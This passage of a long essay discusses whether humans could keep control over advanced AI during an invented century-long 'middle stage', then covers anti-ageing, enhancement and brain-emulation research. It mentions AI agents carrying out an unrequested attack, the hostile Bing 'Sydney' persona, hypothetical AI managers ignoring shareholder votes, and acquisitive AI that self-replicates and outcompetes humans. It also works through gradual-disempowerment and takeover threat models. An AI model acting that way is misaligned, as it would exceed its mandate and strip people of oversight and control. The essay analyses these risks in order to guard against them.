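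Releasing improvements slowly, so that people have more to look forward to, requires somebody to hold them back. That might be harmless for new kinds of entertainment, but a government that did it with a cure for depression would be leaving people ill. Individuals could pace themselves instead, but they would need the self-control not to skip ahead, and a challenge feels different when you can end it by asking a machine.

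Bayesian Investor, in a review of *Deep Utopia*, questions whether people need purpose at all. Some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, a point Bostrom mentions only briefly, and the need for it may come largely from the culture he and his readers share. Someone who lived for millions of years would probably feel differently about it. This is a good reason not to treat today's intuitions as final, but people in the middle stage would have only an ordinary lifetime to outgrow them.

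None of these answers describes a particular life. Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* quotes a reviewer who complains that the book *Deep Utopia* surveys all the possible answers without making specific predictions. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten wanted a story set in the utopia, but isn't sure he could write one in which the characters' lives seemed happy and meaningful to today's readers. A story set in the middle stage would be much easier to write, since its characters could still fall ill, fail an audition or lose an election.

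Alexander also points out that Bostrom barely touches on politics, which many philosophers have considered the most human activity. Yudkowsky makes a related complaint about Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which people live in comfort while superintelligent machines do nearly everything that matters. Deciding how to live together and checking what the machines do is the only kind of necessary work the scenario guarantees, since human control depends on it. But casting one vote among millions may not give anyone much sense of purpose. And if AI systems came to govern better than people do, a voter who overruled them would slightly harm others by insisting on doing the job personally, as Bostrom's parent does.

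## Could humans keep control for decades?

Citizens can overrule AI systems only as long as governments answer to citizens. The scenario depends on this throughout its middle stage, which lasts 95 years in the invented timeline. A violent AI takeover would end human control visibly, but people could also hand over one decision after another, each time for a good reason, and discover decades later that they couldn't take them back.

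### Obedience, ownership and steering

"Humans control AI" can mean three different things:

- AI systems obey. They do what the people in charge of them ask, and stop when told to.
- Humans own the assets. The machines, land and companies legally belong to people, who receive the income.
- Humans steer the institutions. People decide where society goes, through governments, courts and other bodies that they can correct.

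The scenario requires steering, and enough obedience from AI systems that people can reverse what the systems do. People can easily mistake obedience or ownership for steering because the three usually go together today.

Humans could own everything and have perfectly obedient AI systems but still not control the outcome. For example, every shipping company might tell its AI systems to cut costs because it would otherwise go bankrupt, and the result might be a polluted ocean that no owner wanted. Humans could also keep ownership even if AI systems didn't obey them. A family might hold shares in a mining company whose AI managers pay dividends every year but ignore a shareholder vote to close a mine.

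Humans could steer an economy without owning it. If foreigners own most of a country's factories, its citizens can still tax and regulate them. A parliament could do the same to factories owned by AI systems, provided it could enforce its laws. Steering also doesn't require AI systems to obey everyone. ChatGPT refuses to help people mix poisons, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, points out that it would refuse an OpenAI employee too. He considers this an early and arguably benign loss of control. The person asking does lose control, but people wrote the rule and can still change it.

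AI systems don't yet obey reliably, as OpenAI's agents showed when they carried out an attack no one had requested. Better training might fix that, but it wouldn't determine who is in control.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine the future. Being able to reset them matters because people will sometimes choose badly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By that test, a society could delegate nearly everything and stay in control, as long as it could still change the objectives and the rules. However, formal authority can outlast real influence. British monarchs still approve every law, but none has refused since 1708.

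### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose control without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and boycotts, and partly because nothing works without human labour and thought.
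3. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Economies, cultures and states already reward some things that harm people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one of them spreads to the others.
6. If they all drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable even to feed themselves.

Consumers buy about 70% of American output, and most income goes to workers. People therefore decide most of what the economy makes, and they can pay for it because employers need their work. If AI did that work, people would lose both their wages and the power to strike. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. Workers would also have less reason to learn skills that machines might soon have, which would make them easier to replace.

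Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people get richer, but a growing part of the economy serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities, even though entertainment may cost almost nothing. Relative disempowerment would be harder to notice, because wages, dividends and lifespans could all look good for decades.

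Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined every community that held it tended to disappear. This protection weakens if AI systems write, recommend and pass on most stories and arguments. An early example of AI helping to spread a pattern of behaviour is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then slip into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

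People might still make more art than ever. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures have little influence on the countries around them.

Individuals can lose some control over their own lives long before a whole culture does. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks at how people use language models, treats deferring to AI as disempowering only when it distorts a person's picture of reality or leads them to value judgments that aren't really their own. The paper also expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. Humans can remain on these teams long after they have stopped making the decisions.

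States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. That gave rulers a reason to educate their subjects and extend their rights, and it gave soldiers the power to refuse orders. Tax revenue could come from AI's output instead, and AI could do the work of soldiers and officials. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. With automated police and surveillance, a government could stop a protest before it grew large enough to matter.

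The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, which live off oil or other resources and depend less on taxing their citizens. Saudi Arabia and Oman are better evidence about control than poorer rentier states, because their citizens can live comfortably and still have little say in how the state is run. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, mistakenly groups them with Venezuela as countries where most people live in abject poverty. Norway is a counterexample, with large oil revenues and a healthy democracy. But it was a democracy long before it found oil, which supports the paper's advice to pass AI taxes before governments stop needing their citizens.

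Kulveit and colleagues don't expect the state to fix problems in the economy, or culture to fix problems in the state, without creating new ones. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a dividend, people have an income again, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Giving voters more power might help, but it would also make the state more vulnerable to whoever or whatever shapes voters' opinions. This is a serious problem for the scenario because its middle stage relies on such payments.

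The third step in the argument seems the most important and the most open to doubt. Democracies pay pensioners, who vote but do little paid work, which suggests that people can keep political influence without being economically useful. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and human officials count their votes. No democracy has tried to keep its institutions honest when almost nobody was useful to them.

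### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people usually organise when they feel threatened. People may also react to what they expect AI to do. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. In the same way, fear of losing control could cause strikes, bans or violent conflict before AI systems were capable of taking over much. Jedlička calls such a rupture a "social singularity".

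Some people are already resisting, including through local campaigns against American data centres, which makes a smooth, unnoticed loss of human control less likely. But it doesn't make lasting human control much more likely, because a backlash can also bring a strongman to power or start a war. Opposition would also have to continue after life got better, and people who fight a data centre that raises their electricity bills may later vote for an AI-run health service that cures their parents.

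Protest is most effective while employers and governments still need people, so a movement that forms in the 2030s could win protections that one in the 2080s couldn't. On this view, the slow takeoff helps only if the early years are used to write rules that will still work when people have less leverage.

### The landowners who lost their lead

People could own the machines and live off them, as aristocrats once lived off their land, and still lose control. The AI researcher Beren Millidge points out that landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the government. Within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force at best, in many countries without a violent revolution.

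Millidge gives several reasons. The most valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories and railways. Most growth came from new firms, which landowners often didn't know about or couldn't buy into, and many of those firms grew by reinvesting their own profits. Even people who invested in the right companies knew much less about them than the managers did. Investors in an AI-run company would be at an even greater disadvantage, because its managers could think faster and know more than any shareholder.

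If existing owners capture only half of the new wealth each year, their holdings grow by 5% a year when the economy grows by 10%. After 30 years their share of total wealth falls from 100% to about 25%, although they are more than four times as rich. Millidge thinks that even today's incumbents probably capture less than half.

He also argues that people would have to capture all of the new wealth to keep their position. That is true over many centuries, but in the middle stage the outcome depends heavily on how much they fail to capture. If 1% of new wealth went to other owners, the original owners would still hold about 92% after 95 years at the same growth rate.

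The landowners lost their lead to other people, whereas wealth can pass to AI systems only if the law lets them own things, or if companies build up fortunes that no human effectively controls. Millidge sees little commercial reason to build AI agents that work for themselves, since customers would prefer agents that work for them. He thinks self-serving agents are more likely to arise through mistakes, malice or companies gradually granting more autonomy. He also expects human political power to outlast human economic power, and thinks people would probably live much better than they do now while their share of the economy shrank.

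### When supervision costs too much

Steven Byrnes worries about competition between people who supervise their AI systems and people who don't. A firm that lets its AI make fast decisions for reasons nobody understands will have an advantage over a firm that checks them. The less careful firm ends up with more resources, so the typical level of supervision could quickly fall towards zero, even if no firm wants this. Aguirre similarly expects companies and armies to hand over control because keeping it would put them at too great a disadvantage.

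A firm might avoid the problem by involving people only in a few important decisions. If an AI system takes 20 days to design a new product and a human review takes one more, dropping the review makes the firm only 5% faster. Many firms would gladly accept that delay for safety. But once the AI needs only one day, dropping the review makes the firm twice as fast. The temptation to drop the review grows as AI gets faster, even if the review still takes only a day.

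Law can remove some of this pressure by making everyone wait. Airlines don't gain an advantage by skipping safety inspections if regulators ground the ones that try. That works within a country, but a country that requires long reviews may lose business to one that doesn't. Such rules are even harder to enforce in war, where the faster side may win before anyone can act.

### A small gap in growth

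A simple example shows how competition could shift wealth. Humans direct 90% of an economy's wealth at the start and AI systems run the other 10%. Everything earns 12% a year. People spend a third of their return on living, so their wealth grows by 8%. The AI-run part consumes nothing beyond its operating costs and grows by the full 12%. After t years the human share is

0.9 × 1.08^t / (0.9 × 1.08^t + 0.1 × 1.12^t).

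| Years from the start | Human-directed share | Human-directed wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 times |
| 25 | 78% | 6.8 times |
| 50 | 59% | 47 times |
| 75 | 37% | 320 times |
| 100 | 19% | 2,200 times |

People lose their majority after about 60 years, well within the middle stage, even though they have become richer every year and nobody has stolen from them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It is also a form of selection, because wealth that its managers reinvest comes to dominate wealth that people enjoy.

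The growth rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. A tax that took a third of the AI-run income would lower its growth to 8% and keep the human share at 90% for as long as the tax lasted. If evasion halved the effect, AI-run wealth would grow by 10%, and people would still direct 59% of wealth after 100 years. Even a partly evaded tax would therefore delay the loss of human control for a long time. But a government would have to enforce it against companies that were growing more powerful, and the share people lost in a single decade without it would be hard to recover.

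A law could instead forbid AI systems from accumulating wealth for themselves and require the businesses they run to pay a third of their profits to human owners. That would have the same effect on the growth of those businesses as the tax, and people could also invest the payments.

If people owned all the AI-run companies from the start, they would own 100% of the wealth on every date in the table. In the last row, AI managers would run 81% of that wealth. Whether that mattered would depend on the shareholders' ability to dismiss or redirect the managers. Human ownership therefore provides people with income much more easily than it gives them control over what the companies do.

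The example also assumes that people always spend a third of their return. After a century they would be spending 2,200 times as much as at the start. If their spending instead stopped growing after 30 years, when they would be ten times as rich, they would reinvest more and more of their income, and their share would level off at about 67%. People with limited wants would therefore keep much more influence than people who always wanted more, provided they chose to use it.

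### Would ordinary human life survive a kind takeoff?

Raymond Arnold made a bleaker argument in 2025. He grants many of the optimists' assumptions: the takeoff is smooth, power is spread out, defence is easier than attack, the first powerful AI systems are fairly kind, and the Earth becomes a protected zone with something like property rights. He still guesses that most biological humans would die out within 10 to 80 years, or would upload or alter themselves sooner than they would like. He describes his confidence as moderate and considers 80 years unrealistically long.

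He argues that some AI systems will care more about people than others, and some will be keener to acquire resources. The acquisitive ones will end up with more and will build successors like themselves. Because AI systems can copy and redesign themselves quickly, many generations could pass within a few years, so kindness in the first generation is not enough unless it survives in all the later ones. There may be plenty for everybody for a time, but once AI systems have claimed the resources of the solar system, they will compete for what is left, including the Earth.

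Arnold illustrates the temptation with the video game *Factorio*, in which a stranded player builds factories on a planet with hostile native creatures. When Arnold played, he tried not to harm them, but the only oil he could find at first was under one of their colonies. It took him a long time to find another oil field. He argues that a well-meaning power repeatedly faces situations where taking what it needs would be much easier.

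The timetable looks too short if it depends on using up the solar system. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as people use now. Energy use would take about 117 years to reach that level at 30% growth a year, and about 320 years at 10%. Reaching it in 80 years would require 47% growth a year. But even 30% growth would strain the Earth's energy supply within decades, which would put early pressure on the protected zone unless industry moved into space.

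Selection also doesn't have to favour acquisitive AI. Today, models spread when customers like them and developers keep running them, which rewards usefulness and at least the appearance of obedience. Arnold's process takes over only when AI systems can earn money, copy themselves and build successors without human permission, so the start of independent reproduction is a much better warning sign than the level of AI ability. Arnold also allows that AI systems might foresee the problem and agree to stop it. They would have to do so while the ones that still cared about people were strong enough to enforce the agreement, and he thinks that might require something with extraordinary power, which could be a singleton.

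### AI advisers, laws and stronger defences

People could use AI to improve their own judgment as well as to replace it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with automated negotiations. They also suggest better forecasting tools, so voters could see a policy's likely effects. A citizen might ask several independent AI advisers to explain a 3,000-page bill and find where they disagree, which would be more scrutiny than most laws get today.

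AI advisers can only help people who want to hear the truth. Byrnes expects that some people would ignore an adviser that contradicted them, or replace it with one that flattered them. METR's finding that models are weaker at judgment than at coding also suggests that AI may learn to do the work before it learns to advise people on which work is worth doing. If the advice became so good that nobody rejected it, the human decision would become a formality. Aguirre asks at what point a chief executive with a brilliant AI adviser is just clicking "yes, go ahead".

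Property law and other legal protections would give people something firmer to rely on. Legislators could require human approval for critical decisions, limit what AI systems may own and insist on laws that people can understand. Kulveit and colleagues support such measures but expect most limits on AI influence to be stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. Countries that accept the cost may also fall behind those that don't, so citizens could have the least power in the countries with the strongest economies.

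A stopgap might still be enough, because this scenario needs human control to last only several generations. Legal limits have lasted that long before, though usually in societies where the people they protected could strike, fight or refuse to pay. Governments could at least watch for signs that people were losing influence, while there was still time to do something about it. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much it spends without supervision and how complex legislation has become.

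Better defences would reduce the need to hand power to anybody. If every laboratory could produce a deadly virus, frightened citizens might accept total surveillance, perhaps by AI. Cheap vaccines, air filters and secure software would make such threats less frightening. The *intelligence curse* essays propose these defences partly to weaken the case for centralising power, alongside more democratic institutions and AI that answers directly to individual users. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that humanity has been resilient because its many parts tend not to fail in the same way at the same time. If every government relied on the same few AI models, one flaw could affect them all.

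Arnold doubts that defence can work in the very long run, because a power that had seized the resources of many stars could overwhelm a defender that hadn't. This is much less of a concern during the 95 years of the middle stage than afterwards.

### Limits on autonomous AI

Aguirre would avoid the problem by not building AI that people can't control. In *Keep the Future Human*, he imagines a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster than the executive does. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the staff does 33 days of work. Superintelligent AI would also be far more sophisticated than its supposed boss, and Aguirre compares controlling it to a fern controlling General Motors. The company's rules might require it to do what the fern wants, but it is hard to see what that would mean. He therefore expects such AI to absorb its builders' power rather than add to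 it.

The comparison is a little unfair, because people, unlike ferns, can state their goals. A devoted nurse can look after a baby well even though the baby can't give orders. But the baby isn't in charge, so the example supports Aguirre's claim about control, even though it suggests that life under superintelligence could be pleasant.

His proposed limit concerns AI that combines three properties: high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a chatbot that only answers questions is general but passive. Aguirre would allow both as "Tool AI". To prevent the full combination, he proposes four measures:

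- Developers would measure and report the computing power they use.
- Governments would cap the total computing power behind any model, initially at 10^27 operations, and the speed at which it runs, at 10^20 operations per second.
- Companies that built highly autonomous, general and capable AI would be liable for any harm it did, even if nobody could prove negligence, and executives could be personally liable.
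- Licences would demand stronger evidence of safety as systems became more capable.

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, which should make the caps easier to enforce. But Aguirre admits that computing power is a rough measure and that a cap probably wouldn't prevent AGI unless it was very low. The cap would also have to keep falling as software improved, as would any limit based on chips.

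The proposal also conflicts with the scenario, in which AI far surpasses skilled people by 2055. Aguirre's rules would prevent this at least until people had good reason to believe they could control such AI. He thinks Tool AI could provide almost everything people want from AI. That may be true of medicine, and narrow but autonomous robots could do much of the physical work. But abundance would probably take longer, since people would remain involved in more of the research and management. Slower growth may be worth accepting in a scenario that depends on lasting human control.

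The economist Jakub Growiec focuses instead on who makes the decisions. He argues that technology determines which options a society has but doesn't force it to take any of them. People have carried out every technological change so far, so in that sense they have always been in control, even when nobody planned the result. AI could end this by making the choices itself. *The Economics of p(doom)*, which Growiec co-wrote, includes a future in which a benevolent AI has taken over and people live in abundance. Their lives might look much like those in the scenario's middle stage, except when they wanted something the AI didn't think was good for them.

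### Control by a few people

Human control could also fail if a few humans took it from the rest. AI systems might obey perfectly while one company's board or one ruling family owned every asset and made every important decision. Nobody else could correct those decisions, so this would not be human control as the scenario defines it.

Obedient AI makes this danger worse. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, some of whom might disobey, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states have had to staff their security services with people. A ruler with automated forces wouldn't have that problem. So research that makes AI more obedient reduces the risk of a takeover by AI but could increase the risk of a takeover by people, unless the systems also refuse orders to break the law and someone other than the ruler decides what they refuse.

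Aguirre expects power to concentrate in a handful of giant companies, which might then take over governments or be taken over by them. He also thinks the race to control superintelligent AI could start a war. If one country seemed close to succeeding, its nuclear-armed rivals would see a threat to their existence and might attack while they still could. He thinks it would matter little whether the leading country had good intentions, because its rivals couldn't rely on them.

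The remedies for rogue AI and for human tyranny partly conflict. A single secure laboratory makes it easier to stop dangerous AI from spreading, but whoever runs the laboratory could become too powerful. Giving everybody strong AI prevents a monopoly but also arms criminals. Some arrangements limit both dangers. For example, Aguirre mentions hardware that could run only with the permission of several separate authorities, so no government could switch it on alone. Ordinary constitutional rules, such as protecting judges from dismissal by the executive, would also help. These would be much easier to establish before anybody had an automated army.

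### Could lasting control wrong the AI systems?

The discussion so far has treated human control as good, but if AI systems have interests of their own, keeping them obedient for a century could be a serious wrong. They would do nearly all the work, receive none of the income and have no say in the laws that governed them. People who defended this arrangement because it made them rich would resemble many earlier defenders of forced labour.

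Nobody knows whether AI systems can have such interests. Aguirre notes that without a reliable theory of consciousness, we can't rule out creating digital beings that suffer, and we can't trust what AI systems report about their own experience. Humanity's record with other species is not encouraging either. He observes that people have developed ethical systems for treating some animals well, but he also points to factory farms as a counterexample.

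One reply is that people could control society's direction without mistreating anyone. They could forbid cruelty to AI systems, let them refuse distressing tasks and set aside resources for them, while keeping the final say on laws and on what AI systems may build. Equal votes would be difficult anyway, because an AI system could make enough copies of itself to win an election. Children and foreign residents also have rights but can't vote. However, children grow up and foreigners can often become citizens, whereas an AI system might remain subordinate for as long as it existed.

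A developer might instead try to build AI that wants nothing except to help. That would remove the frustration, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks it wrong to design a being for contented service. It would be safer not to create AI that seems likely to have interests until people understand the question better. Narrow tools may be less likely to have interests, which would be a second reason to prefer Tool AI, but nobody can test this yet.

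The objection is weaker against temporary control than against permanent control. Aguirre accepts that humanity may one day choose to hand over power to wiser machines, after long study and with everyone able to take part in the decision. A society that kept control for its own safety, protected AI systems from suffering and kept reviewing their status would have a much better defence than one that had decided never to consider the question.

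## Which transhumanist capabilities would arrive later, and what holds them back?

The middle stage lasts only as long as people keep roughly the bodies and minds they have now. By the time it starts, in about 2055, AI systems are already far better at science than any human. If they needed only a few years to work out how to stop ageing or copy a mind, the middle stage would end almost as soon as it began. So something other than a lack of intelligence must delay these technologies, for as long as 95 years in the invented timeline.

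### A century of biology in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei guesses that powerful AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI as millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and can direct experiments in real laboratories.

He argues that a handful of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Since most of these discoveries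 don't depend on one another, AI could pursue many at once.

Amodei doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up, because he thinks five things limit what intelligence can do:

- The outside world has its own pace. Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Researchers may lack the data to choose between good theories.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict.
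- Laws, trial rules and people's habits get in the way.
- Nobody can break the laws of physics.

Suppose a new treatment takes ten years, five spent thinking and five waiting for cells, animals and patients. If AI did the thinking a hundred times faster, the treatment would still take just over five years. To deliver it in one year, AI would also have to cut the waiting to about eleven months. Amodei thinks this is possible for treatments that work very well. In his view, trials are slow mostly because the average new drug barely works, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID, for example, in nine months.

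Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists, which he thought could be as early as 2026. The models that failed Epoch's test on its own staff's work don't obviously qualify as powerful AI, so nobody can yet say whether his estimate was right. He repeats his caveat about the physical world in *The Adolescence of Technology*. One human constraint, funding, may have got worse. The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) reports deep anxiety among neuroscientists about cuts to American research funding, and better AI can't approve research budgets.

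### Slowing and reversing ageing

Bodies age as damage builds up in their cells and their repair systems weaken. A treatment could slow the damage, or it could undo some of it by clearing out worn-out cells, replacing them or resetting them to a younger state. Amodei says existing drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, but nobody has yet shown that a drug slows ageing in people.

He guesses that AI could double the human lifespan to about 150, and points out that life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century too. The comparison is weak, as he partly concedes, because the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children. The oldest person on record died in 1997 at 122, so reaching 150 would require changing how people age.

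Even a drug that did this would be hard to recognise. Suppose researchers give it to 1,000 people aged 50 and a placebo to another 1,000. At 50, the risk of dying within a year is 0.4%, and it normally doubles every eight years, which is roughly realistic. If the drug halves the speed of ageing, the risk for those taking it doubles every 16 years instead.

| Years since the trial began | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug |
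|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 22 |
| 10 | 62 | 49 |
| 20 | 193 | 120 |
| 30 | 437 | 218 |

After ten years the difference is 13 deaths, which could easily be luck. With 10,000 people in each group, ten years would be enough. A trial with that many 74-year-olds would take only about five years, because more of them would die, but it wouldn't show how the drug affects someone who takes it from the age of 50. Finding out whether people treated at 50 live to 150 would take a century. If treatment began in 2055, the first answer would come in 2155, just after the middle stage ends. People born in 2060 might therefore take the drug for decades without knowing whether it would keep them alive to 150.

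Trials of anti-ageing drugs would be faster if researchers had a trusted substitute for measuring lifespan, perhaps a blood test that shows how fast someone is ageing. If a year's change in the result reliably predicted later deaths, researchers could complete ten trials in sequence in the ten years that one large trial of 50-year-olds would otherwise take. Amodei thinks such a measure may be the most important thing ageing research lacks, provided that a drug can't improve the result without improving health.

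Old blood samples could show within months that an ageing test predicts death, but not that a drug which improves the test result also delays death. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. A large trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. At least one group of researchers would therefore still have to wait and count deaths among people taking an ageing drug.

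Reversing ageing would be easier to demonstrate than slowing it, though probably harder to do. If 80-year-olds regained the muscles and kidneys of 60-year-olds, doctors would notice within a year. People could then repeat the treatment every decade without waiting for proof that it would get them to 150. Amodei suggests that people might live long enough to receive still better treatments, until most people alive today could live as long as they wanted, but he admits that biology may not allow it.

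Drug approval rules add a further delay. Regulators generally approve drugs for particular diseases and don't count ageing as one, so a company first has to show that its drug helps with something like heart failure. Governments could change this quickly, but they would probably still want long safety trials, since healthy 50-year-olds would be taking the drug for the rest of their lives.

### Cognitive enhancement

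Drugs such as caffeine, modafinil and Ritalin already help people stay alert or concentrate. Amodei expects researchers to find many more, along with other methods such as magnetic stimulation. Trials can be short because a drug for concentration works within hours. But concentrating better is very different from being more intelligent, and a laboratory test score may be a poor predictor of how well someone thinks over a whole career.

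The results of genetic enhancement would take much longer to see. Children conceived in 2055 would be 25 in 2080, and any harm that appeared only in old age would show up in the 2130s. Many genes with small effects contribute to mental abilities, so parents would choose among embryos or edit a large number of genes at once. Amodei discusses embryo screening mainly for preventing disease, and he warns that parents could unknowingly select against good traits that go with the bad ones. The law is also stricter on genetic enhancement than on drugs. After He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, a Chinese court sent him to prison.

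Brain implants are the third route. Electrodes in the brain already let some paralysed people control a computer, but restoring movement takes far less knowledge of the brain than improving thought. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the best electrodes record several thousand neurons at once. Optical methods reach about a million neurons in mice, roughly 1% of the mouse brain. Researchers can record from people only in hospitals, and only from tiny areas of the brain. An implant that improved reasoning would need to connect with many more neurons, and its designers would need to know what those neurons were doing.

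Safety also matters more for healthy people. A paralysed patient may accept brain surgery for the chance to write an email, but a healthy person has much more to lose. Trials would have to follow people for years to see whether implants fail or scar the brain, even though AI could design a better electrode in an afternoon.

### Mood and desire

Amodei guesses that 5 to 10 years of AI-assisted research could produce cures for most mental illness, through drugs, precise stimulation of neurons, better models of the brain and better psychotherapy. He also hopes to improve ordinary life by giving everyone more moments of inspiration, love or deep peace. He thinks this is possible because some people already have such moments far more often than others. It may therefore not require a new kind of mind.

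Medicine can already change some desires. GLP-1 agonists, the new obesity drugs that Amodei mentions, make people less hungry. Most drugs that affect mood act within hours or weeks, so AI could test and improve them much faster than drugs for ageing. Better lab animals might also help. *Scientists Created Mice With Half-Human Brains* (Hashemi, 2026) describes mice with a cortex, the brain's outer layer, grown from human-derived cells. Researchers could use such mice to try a treatment on human neurons before giving it to a person, but they would still need people to report whether it makes life feel more meaningful.

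Faster research won't always show whether a drug that changes mood is a success. Doctors mostly measure mood by asking people how they feel. This works reasonably well for depression, because the patient wants to feel better both before and after treatment. But suppose a drug makes an ambitious person content to watch television all day. Before taking it, she would have called that result a disaster, and afterwards she says she has never been happier. Researchers can record both answers in a trial, but the results won't show which one should count. A society would have to settle that question before it could call the drug a success, and many people would object to letting an employer or government settle it for them.

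### Whole brain emulation

To emulate a brain, researchers would have to record its activity, map its structure and build a working computer model from the two. Mapping destroys the brain, because technicians preserve it with chemicals after death and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. Electron microscopes photograph every slice, AI traces the neurons from one image to the next, and people correct the AI's mistakes. Programmers then turn the map into a model and connect it to a real or simulated body so it can sense and act.

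The largest complete map of an adult brain so far is of a fruit fly. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps 139,255 neurons and the 54.5 million synapses that connect them. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a newer map of a male fly's whole central nervous system.

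Researchers have mapped only small pieces of mammal brains. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, mapped a cubic millimetre containing more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Cutting it into almost 28,000 slices took 12 days, with people watching the machine in shifts around the clock, and five microscopes then took about six months to photograph the slices. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same tissue while the mouse watched videos. In 1979, Francis Crick had given a data set much like this one as an example of the impossible.

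A cubic millimetre is about 0.2% of a mouse brain but only 0.00007% of a human one. At the same pace, five microscopes would need around 700,000 years to photograph a human brain, and 350,000 microscopes would need ten years. Before compression, the images would take up more than two zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives. Abundance would solve this problem, because robots could build more microscopes and run them all at once. Fixed tissue doesn't age, so mapping depends less on the pace of biology than ageing research does.

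AI has already made mapping much cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping the whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that human corrections alone would cost $7–21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now describes a five-year, $100 million project as feasible. Researchers can swell the tissue until its details are visible under cheaper light microscopes, give each neuron its own colour and let AI do most of the tracing. At the same price per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion. This supports Amodei's claim that intelligence can remove some bottlenecks, though nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain for $100 million.

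### Why a wiring map is not a working mind

A wiring map of a brain shows which neurons connect, but electron microscopes reveal little about how strong each connection is, which chemicals it uses or how easily each neuron fires. Hormones and other signalling chemicals also change how whole circuits behave, and the wiring itself changes as an animal learns. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody knows how many of these details a faithful emulation needs.

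The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how much a wiring diagram can leave out. Researchers published the wiring of its roughly 300 neurons in 1986. Forty years later, the best models reproduce some of its behaviour, but none convincingly simulates the whole worm.

Recordings from a living brain could fill in the missing values, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons, mostly too slowly to catch every signal. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep whole-brain recording out of reach in mammals for the foreseeable future. They propose studying small animals to learn rules that predict what a neuron does from its shape and chemistry, then applying those rules to larger brains. The plan is reasonable, but rules learned from flies may not work in people.

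Individual differences make copying a particular person's brain harder than copying a generic human one. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes*, a companion to the fly map, compared two flies and reports that strong connections were largely the same in both, but that the strength of connections varied surprisingly. One fly had almost twice as many cells of the most common type in a region needed for memory. A biologist who studies flies in general can ignore much of this variation, but somebody who wants to be uploaded can't, because the differences between brains include whatever makes people remember different childhoods.

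Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches what a system does, from an emulation, which does it for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on your diary might imitate your style perfectly. But if you asked it about a childhood holiday you never wrote about, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would remember the holiday or know that it had forgotten.

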